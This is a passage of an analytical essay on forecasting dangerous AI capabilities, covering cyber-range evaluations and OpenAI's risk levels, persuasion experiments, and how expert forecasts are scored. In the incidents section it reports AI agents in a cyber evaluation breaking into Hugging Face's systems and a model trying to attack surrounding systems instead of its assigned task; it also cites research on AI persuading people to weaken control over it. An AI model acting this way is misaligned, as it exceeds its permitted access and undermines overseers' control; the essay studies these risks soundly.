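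On AISI's shorter tasks, the success rate rises by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that might score 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about 5 points per doubling. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, which most attackers could afford. A low score on a small token budget is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

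By summer 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI had begun to build harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route for an attacker, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI spent five months preparing the network and that models solved it the first time AISI used it.

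The Astra models succeeded in every attempt and Sol in none, which clearly puts the Astra models ahead, but these rates give almost no indication of the size of the gap. The older GPT-6 Astra had a median cost per solution of $429, about 2.6 times the $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, though this ratio also depends on OpenAI's token prices. The costs apply only to a network with no security team watching it, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

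### The 2025 forecast of Cybench scores

In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues) made a forecast with specific scores and dates for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges meant to represent real professional work. It used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and then used that rating to predict the model's Cybench score.

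They assumed that the best models' Elo ratings rise in a straight line over time, and that scores follow a logistic curve as Elo rises. With x as the release date, the prediction is

score = σ(e(cx + d) + f),

where c and d describe the line and e and f the curve. Multiplying out the brackets leaves a logistic curve in x, the same type of curve that a forecaster could fit to release dates directly. The extra step helps because it uses more data. Researchers can estimate the relationship between Elo and scores from every model they have tested, including those that were never the best available.

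Pimpale and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones on six other benchmarks. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they used the release date alone. But some of these predictions were for only about two months ahead, whereas the Cybench forecast was for at least eleven months ahead.

| Cybench forecast | Simple setup | Best public setup |
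|---|---|---|
| Score in January 2026 | 55% | 66% |
| Date of reaching 90% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

The 95% interval for the December 2026 date ran from April 2026 to April 2029. That wide range covers only uncertainty within the method. Pimpale and colleagues warned that nearly all their data came from models that improved mainly through larger-scale initial training, and they thought reasoning models might make the forecast too cautious.

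Later results on similar tests suggest that it was. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level challenges, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of attempts. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that this type of test may be approaching saturation. These results come from other challenges, so they can't show how far off the Cybench figures were.

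The simple-setup forecast is easier to check because it assumes a fixed limit of 2 million tokens and 50 messages per attempt. The forecast for the best public setup has no such limit, so it could come true without any improvement in the underlying model if someone reaches 90% by using 50 times as many tokens. The same score can therefore represent different abilities, which also affects risk models that use Cybench scores to estimate harm.

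### From "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026. In August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model was "Critical", the next level up. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI had treated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

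A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Neither definition specifies a score, a success rate or a number of systems.

OpenAI based its conclusion on test scores and experts' assessments, without a formula for combining them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did much better than Sol on that too. In expert-led exercises, Astra also found unknown flaws in a protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

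*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the evaluation company Irregular, reached a more limited conclusion. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but that this ability "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both companies may be right, because they tested different systems and nobody has defined how much protection makes a target "hardened". Much of the decision about Astra's level depends on how that word is defined. In Irregular's tests, Astra's success rate at finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from 85% for Sol, but its success rate at avoiding detection was 52%, compared with Sol's 51%. A company that cared mainly about stealth might have seen little reason to move Astra to a higher level.

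The order of the two models is much better supported than the labels for their levels. AISI's results on Zero Energy, three months after OpenAI's decision, separated Astra from Sol completely. But a forecaster can't use the seven months between OpenAI's first High model and its first Critical one to work out how fast capability is rising, because the distance between the levels has no unit and the February model may have been anywhere within the High range.

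### Evidence from real incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was stronger evidence that AI agents could compromise a real organisation than a simulation would have been. Like a single pass on a test, it showed that such an attack was possible but not how often one would succeed.

The incident also gives little information about whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. According to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), Hugging Face reported that the agents took many thousands of actions and that AI reduced the work of reconstructing events from days to hours. There was no comparable attack or investigation at human speed, so neither figure measures one side's advantage over the other.

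Forecasters can't treat the number of incidents as a measure of capability either, because incidents also depend on how models behave. After the attack, OpenAI tested whether its models would try to break into surrounding systems instead of doing an assigned task. With the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests. Astra, the more capable model, never did. Attacks by people also depend on who has access to a model and how well its safeguards work. The Straits Times reported in December that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Those reports show that attackers are using AI, but not how many of the attacks would have happened without it.

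Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has made a forecast that avoids most of these measurement problems. It expects models that anyone can download to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, because such models have recently trailed the best ones by 4 to 6 months. Estimating this lag only requires deciding when one model matches another, and the lag is measured in months, which are equal units. The estimate depends on the test, since AISI found a lag of about four months on its short tasks and seven on its simulated networks. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, these lags point to January and April 2027, both within the forecast. The forecast assumes that the lag will last, and AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether downloadable models will reproduce the most recent jumps.

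## Measuring persuasion

Researchers can measure persuasion in existing units, such as percentage points of agreement, pounds given to charity, or the share of people who intend to vote for a candidate. They can also observe AI's effect on people directly in an experiment, which they can't do with a cyber range or a set of virology questions. Persuasion should be the easiest dangerous capability to forecast if good measurement were enough.

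### How an experiment yields an effect size

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, have a conversation with an AI system that argues for it, and then rate it again. Other participants, chosen at random, chat about something unrelated. The effect is

average final rating after persuasion − average final rating after the unrelated chat.

If the group exposed to persuasion averages 62 and the control group averages 50, the effect is 12 points. The control group is needed because some people change their answer simply because they are asked again. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the difference between them comes from the persuasion or from chance.

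An effect of zero means that the persuasion changed nothing, so effects on a given outcome form a ratio scale, and a 12-point effect is twice a 6-point one. But twice the change in ratings is not necessarily twice the change in conviction, since moving from 45 to 55 may be a bigger change of mind than moving from 85 to 95. Effects measured in money avoid this problem, but points of agreement can't be converted into pounds or votes at a fixed rate.

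### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments. The team, mostly from AISI and the University of Oxford, analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human. The researchers instructed the AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to argue with facts and evidence.

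The human persuaders had strong incentives and, in some cases, a lot of help. All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

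| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points (95% interval) | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

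These intervals are narrow enough to show that AI led and by how much. The laboratory trial in biology, by comparison, couldn't establish whether AI helped novices at all.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised money over seven years. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). The AI's effect was more than three times as large as the canvassers', although the first version of the paper, in June, reported it as nearly three times as large.

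The ratio is much less certain than the difference, because the canvassers' effect might be close to zero. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives the ratio a 95% interval from about 2 to about 11. The difference is 14.7 pence, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The canvassers also had to type, and they might have done better face to face.

An effect size describes a model in a particular setting. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). A forecaster therefore can't assume that the same model would beat coached debaters over the telephone, where it couldn't deliver 294 words at once.

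### Whether fitted curves predicted later models

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested how persuasiveness varies with model size. The researchers showed 25,982 people messages on American political issues, written by 24 language models. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns, and the leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. The researchers forecast that making models larger would add little to the persuasiveness of written messages.

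*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of experiments, with 76,977 people, on conversations with AI. The persuasive effect rose by 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13) for every tenfold increase in the computing power used in training. The fitted curve predicts the same gain from ten times the computing power of the leading models and a gain of 3.19 points from a hundred times.

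The curve fits the leading models poorly, even in the data used to produce it. Grok-3 used an estimated 12 times as much computing power as GPT-4o, so the slope predicts that it would be about 1.7 points more persuasive, but it was 2.7 points less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. That version beat an August 2024 version, thought to be the same size, by 3.5 points, more than the curve predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. The difference came from post-training, the training developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. Among models that developers had post-trained in their own ways, the slope was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85.

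The 2025 results are roughly consistent with the 2024 forecast. They imply effects of about 7.2 points for a written message from GPT-4o and 6.9 for one from GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 probably used more than five times as much computing power. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different experiments. But a forecaster who relied on the 2024 curve would have missed the gain from switching to conversation. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than written messages for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5.

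Nobody appears to have published a proper test of the 2025 curve on later models. AI averaged 13.9 points in the later experiments against debaters and the public, compared with 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. But the later experiments used different issues and always told the models to argue with facts, so computing power may explain little of the increase.

In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, slowing the AI down cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. At the 2025 rate, its persuasive effect should have fallen by 7.5 points, but it fell by 4.2 (2.8 to 5.5). The two studies counted claims with different automated methods, but the result suggests that extra claims have diminishing returns, so linear extrapolation would overestimate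 the persuasiveness of a model that makes even more of them.

### Model judges and simulated audiences

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so some evaluators ask a language model to judge whether an argument would work. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight such judges against ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. It paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts, then had each judge play the original poster and decide whether a reply had changed its view.

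The judges were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Their agreement with the posters, corrected for chance, was between 0.08 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Half of the replies had persuaded the posters, but the published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would count about 80% as persuasive and GLM-4.7 about 33%. An evaluator could therefore more than double a persuasion score just by changing the judge. Averaging the judges wouldn't necessarily help, because they agreed with one another much more than with people.

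This test is demanding because the model must predict what one particular stranger will do after reading one reply. Chen and colleagues give no score for human judges. A model could be poor at this task and still predict average effects fairly well, but evaluators would have to show that by comparing its predictions with human results before relying on them.

Other evaluators simulate the audience. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, found that AI models persuaded simulated voters 76% of the time and human participants 51% of the time. It sets a warning line at 60%, so the choice of audience can determine whether a model crosses it. Nearly every model did with a simulated audience. The report concludes that simulated voters can't stand in for people in risk assessments.

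*ToMAP* (2025) reports better agreement, but on a different question. Human experts read 100 conversations between two AI models and inferred the listening model's final opinion. Their inferences matched the opinion that model reported 78% of the time. This shows that people can tell what a simulated listener claims to believe, but a real listener might have reacted differently to the same arguments.

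Pass-fail scoring discards the size of the effect, whether the listener is a person or a model. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)* counts any shift in the intended direction as a success, however small, and reports success rates from 82.2% to 98.8%. A model that slightly shifts almost every listener's opinion could therefore have a higher success rate than one that reverses the opinions of fewer listeners.

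Evaluators can also use a rubric to score the persuader's behaviour. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a language model checked Gemini 3 Pro's messages about public policy for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. The tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers told Gemini to use them and in 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet participants in the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they changed their beliefs or acted on them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. A count of tactics may show how much a model attempts to manipulate people, but in this study it was a poor predictor of whether participants were persuaded.

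### From effect size to harm

Changing people's opinions doesn't reliably change their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom signed real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second experiment, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the models and prompts that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Arguing with facts changed opinions the most but increased signing the least, perhaps because opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did.

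Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effects on agreement and on action was 0.05. With so few combinations, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.55, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Still, a forecaster can't infer from a five-point gain in agreement how much action will increase.

Effects also vary with the topic and the audience. In the debater experiments, AI's lead over people ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten issues. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and found it most effective on investments and least effective on health. In one experimental condition on health, people who talked to it were less likely to strengthen an existing preference than people who read a set of cards. Results from India usually differed from those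 in the other two countries.

Most of these participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger about a low-stakes topic. Someone deciding whether to hand over their savings, or an engineer deciding whether to trust an AI's code, may react quite differently. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) asked eight experts to rank scenarios in which AI persuades people to weaken their control over it. The experts' rankings differed largely because they disagreed about the size of AI's persuasive effect.

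AI's measured effects on opinions shrank over time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the three opinion experiments, a median of ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the charity experiment. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase an effect, but these experiments didn't test that.

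The number of people a chatbot reaches can matter more than any of this. In a country of 10 million voters, a campaign chatbot that talked to 2% of them and raised their support for its candidate by five percentage points would gain the candidate 10,000 votes if they voted the next day. If the election were ten months away and 14% of the effect remained, as in the resurvey, the gain would be 1,400 votes. If the chatbot had also reached only 0.2% of voters, the gain would be 140 votes, about 70 times smaller than in the first case, even though the chatbot was just as persuasive.

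It is hard to get people to spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot unless they are paid. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) included the cost of getting people's attention, and estimated that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The paper concluded that chatbots probably didn't yet pose a substantial threat to democracies, because campaigns couldn't easily get enough people to talk to them, but predicted that the risk would grow as more people used chatbots.

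Each participant in the experiments also heard only one persuader. In an election, both campaigns might use AI, and their effects could largely cancel. Even without an opponent, the gain depends on what the AI replaces. A campaign might gain the full 12.8 points that AI achieved in the canvasser experiment if it uses AI to hold conversations that would not otherwise have happened, but only the 5.9-point difference between AI and canvassers if it uses AI in their place.

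Finally, an effect size doesn't show whether anyone was harmed. Raising money for Save the Children isn't dangerous, and a ten-point change in opinion could leave someone better or worse informed. In the debater experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. Researchers could measure harm more directly by testing how many people an AI could talk out of their savings, but, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical. They used small sums and invented products instead, so someone still has to estimate how much more or less often the same tactics would work when people have a lot to lose.

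## Probabilities given by experts and forecasters

A forecaster can give the probability of a harm without estimating the size of the capability behind it. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that, by the end of 2028, a British court will convict a person of using a chatbot to defraud at least 1,000 people. The general objection to forecasting dangerous capabilities in numbers doesn't apply here, because the forecast doesn't include an estimate of persuasive ability. People only need to be able to agree later on whether the event happened.

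The 20% is worth acting on only if there is a reason to trust it. The usual reason is the forecaster's past record, which requires a scoring method and someone to judge the outcomes correctly.

### Scoring a probability

A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

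*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. Its questions included whether OpenAI would report higher risk levels for its models by the end of 2025. The forecasts and outcomes below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, and the last column applies the formula.

| Level OpenAI would report | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
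|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity: Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: High | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy: Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion: High | 40% | None | None |

The three scores average 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions about one company's reports are far too few to show that the group lacked skill.

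The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If someone believes the chance is q but states p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on what they state, and it is zero when p equals q. Someone who believes 30% expects a score of 0.21 if they say 30% and 0.25 if they say 10%. Statisticians call a rule that rewards honesty in this way a proper scoring rule.

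Calibration is a separate test, which a forecaster passes if about 30% of the events they call 30% likely happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose five of ten events happen. One forecaster gives all ten a 50% chance. Another gives 80% to five events, of which four happen, and 20% to the other five, of which one happens. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second has 0.16 (lower is better), because the second could tell likely events from unlikely ones.

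### Errors in judging the outcome

When a forecast concerns a capability, someone usually has to run a test to find out whether the event happened, and the problems of measurement return. Suppose there is a 5% chance that next year's best model can guide a novice through making a virus. The deciding test has 80% sensitivity, meaning that it detects the capability in 80% of the models that have it. Its specificity is 90%, so it correctly clears 90% of the models that don't. The chance that the test reports the capability is

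0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.04 + 0.095 = 13.5%.

If a model has a 5% chance of having a dangerous capability, and a test reports the capability in 80% of models that have it and 10% of models that don't, the chance of a positive report is 13.5%. About 70% of positive reports would be false. When forecasts are scored against the test, a forecaster who correctly said 5% would on average score worse than one who said 13.5%, so forecasters are rewarded for predicting the test's result instead of the capability. The test results would also understate changes in the risk. If the true chance doubled to 10%, the chance of a positive report would rise only to 17%.

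Anyone who knew the error rates could work backwards from 13.5% to 5%. But if the specificity were 95%, 13.5% would imply a true chance of about 11%. To find the error rates, evaluators need another way to know which models have the capability, so they face the coordination problem again.

Forecasting platforms often avoid having to measure a capability by asking about a public statement instead. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would report that a model had reached a given level. Such a report is easy to check, but the company decides whether to make it. The question about chemical and biological weapons resolved as "yes" in a year when OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as High while saying that it lacked definitive evidence. Epoch AI concluded that forecasters had underestimated how much models help non-experts. That may be right, but the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no clear benefit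 on its main tasks, so the outcome may partly reflect OpenAI's caution. The persuasion question was never resolved because OpenAI removed the category from its framework in April 2025.

Another method is to let a panel's judgment settle the question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert said 80%. This question will have an answer even if nobody builds a good test for such a system, but the answer will record the panel's opinion. Such questions are also easy to misreport. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, after readers found an error involving a question that asked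 for a prediction of what panelists would say.

### Forecasts of AI progress and their results

That panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, a three-year project that regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. Its members disagree a great deal. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

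In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

The forecast was clearly too low, but the result is weaker evidence of how large the advance was. A reader pointed out that the set had 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous four leaders had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The benchmark's problems change over time, which may be why another account gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025.

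The panel's forecast for METR's 80% time horizon began to look too low even sooner. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists predicted the longest horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the medians as 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's median and was within half an hour of the other two. If the horizon had kept doubling every four months from 1.5 hours, it would have reached about 6 hours by the end of December.

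Other forecasters did better on benchmarks. The 421 people in the 2025 survey were mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, and their medians, as Epoch AI reports them, were often close:

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
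| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, the only one of the four that tests a dangerous capability. The statistical forecast by Pimpale and colleagues, 66% for January 2026 with the best public setup, was also too low, by about 16 points. Published scores depend on what companies choose to publish as well as on what models can do, and some respondents had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores because these would bring more scrutiny.

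Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, scored her own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. She then made forecasts for 2026, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* she wrote that her predictions for software engineering felt much too conservative only a month later.

### Todd's review of 18 months

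The writer Benjamin Todd published the broadest review so far, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, on 24 October 2026. He compared forecasts made over the previous 18 months with what had happened since. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, and experts somewhat less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, but he thinks anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have forecast well.

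Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, included his own misses. He had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030, higher than most panelists predicted. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI claimed such a solution in September 2026, but mathematicians may need years to confirm it, so forecasts about it may stay unscored until then.

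Not every forecast was too low. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and Todd may have overestimated AI revenue for the end of 2026.

The review is good evidence that forecasters expected slower progress than occurred, but the evidence is weaker than the number of misses suggests. Todd chose which forecasts to include, and many of the misses have the same cause. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of 2024 would last. Forecasters who expected a slowdown therefore underestimated progress in mathematics, programming and time horizons, so these misses are closer to one wrong judgement than to several independent ones.

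In explaining his own errors, Todd said he had not fully appreciated that, early on, benchmark scores tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not 10% to 12%. A forecaster who extrapolates from past scores has to decide which gains count as equal, and so assumes a scale of capability, even if the forecast is only another score and doesn't mention such a scale.

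### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's study of epidemics asked about a much rarer event. Its specialists, more than half of whom had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and its superforecasters considered thirteen scenarios. In each, they supposed that researchers had obtained certain results from AI models in early 2026, and then estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028. Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk* gives medians for both groups:

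| Supposition | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a written test | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| AI helps 10% of non-experts make influenza, writes plausible attack plans, and helps non-experts obtain the DNA 90% of the time | 2.3% | 3% |

The two groups almost agreed on the baseline but disagreed about the written test, which the superforecasters thought would not quite double the risk.

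By the time the study came out in July 2025, o3 had matched the best team on the written test. Specialists who believed their own conditional forecasts should then have raised their estimates from 0.3% towards 1.5%.

A later survey suggests that forecasters as a whole did not raise their estimates after the condition was met. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about nearly the same event some months after o3 had met the condition, and the median was still 0.3%. These were separate surveys, so the figures don't prove that anyone contradicted themselves. But people who imagine an AI matching top virologists may also imagine that much else has changed. Their conditional forecast would then reflect those other changes too, so it can't be used as the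 effect of the test result alone.

In the later survey, a quarter of the respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. After they learned that AI had not helped more novices complete the laboratory trial's core tasks, 26 people lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

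People disagree about whether governments should use figures like these at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) discuss the probability that AI causes human extinction. They reposted the essay in October 2026 because such figures had become more prominent in public debate. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

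One way to estimate a probability is from a reference class, a set of similar past events. Car insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for extinction by AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of them is informative about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

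A probability can also be based on a theory. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how their frequency falls with size. Physicists can estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. There is no comparable model of AI development.

Experts and forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

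Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is impossible in practice to tell from someone's record whether they overestimate rare risks, although a good record could otherwise be a reason to trust one person's judgement over another's. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts before the first was 95% likely to have the better Brier score.

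This conclusion is too strong, because the figure of a trillion depends heavily on the setup. If both people answered the same questions, and every question was about an event with a true probability below 1%, about 800 questions would be enough. Researchers could plausibly collect 800 questions about unlikely events in politics, business and technology. The harder problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor raise first, is that skill on those questions may be unrelated to skill at forecasting extinction.

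Narayanan and Kapoor exempt most other forecasts of AI. In the new preface, they write that quantifying forecasts is generally good and that Narayanan advises LEAP. They accept that someone who has predicted past AI milestones well will probably predict future ones well. But they worry that a milestone question precise enough to score may not mean much. For example, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defines parity by performance on graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% but think it has little relevance to policy.

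The epidemic forecasts have more evidence behind them than forecasts of extinction, but less than forecasts of milestones. Laboratory accidents, past weapons programmes and failed plots provide some reference classes, and the laboratory trial measured one step of the process. But nobody has observed an AI-enabled epidemic, and the 200-fold range of answers suggests that the available evidence only weakly constrains people's judgement.

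### Whether decisions need a number anyway

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments can't avoid relying on a probability. Suppose a law on DNA screening would cost $1 billion a year and halve the annual chance of an epidemic that does $1 trillion of damage. The law pays for itself if the chance without it is above 0.2% a year. A legislature that rejects the law because of its cost acts as if the chance is lower, even if no one has written down a figure. Critics can at least dispute a stated figure and, in some cases, score it against what happens.

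The example also shows that an unreliable probability is little help in deciding on the law. The middle half of answers in the later survey ranged from 0.005% to 1%. The law would prevent $25 million of expected damage a year at the low end and $5 billion at the high end, so a legislator could cite a respectable forecast to support either vote.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader of the essay replied that the risk could also be high, and that policies should do well in that case too. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom, and therefore require stronger evidence for high estimates than for low ones. This is a defensible political principle, but it isn't evidence for the low estimates.

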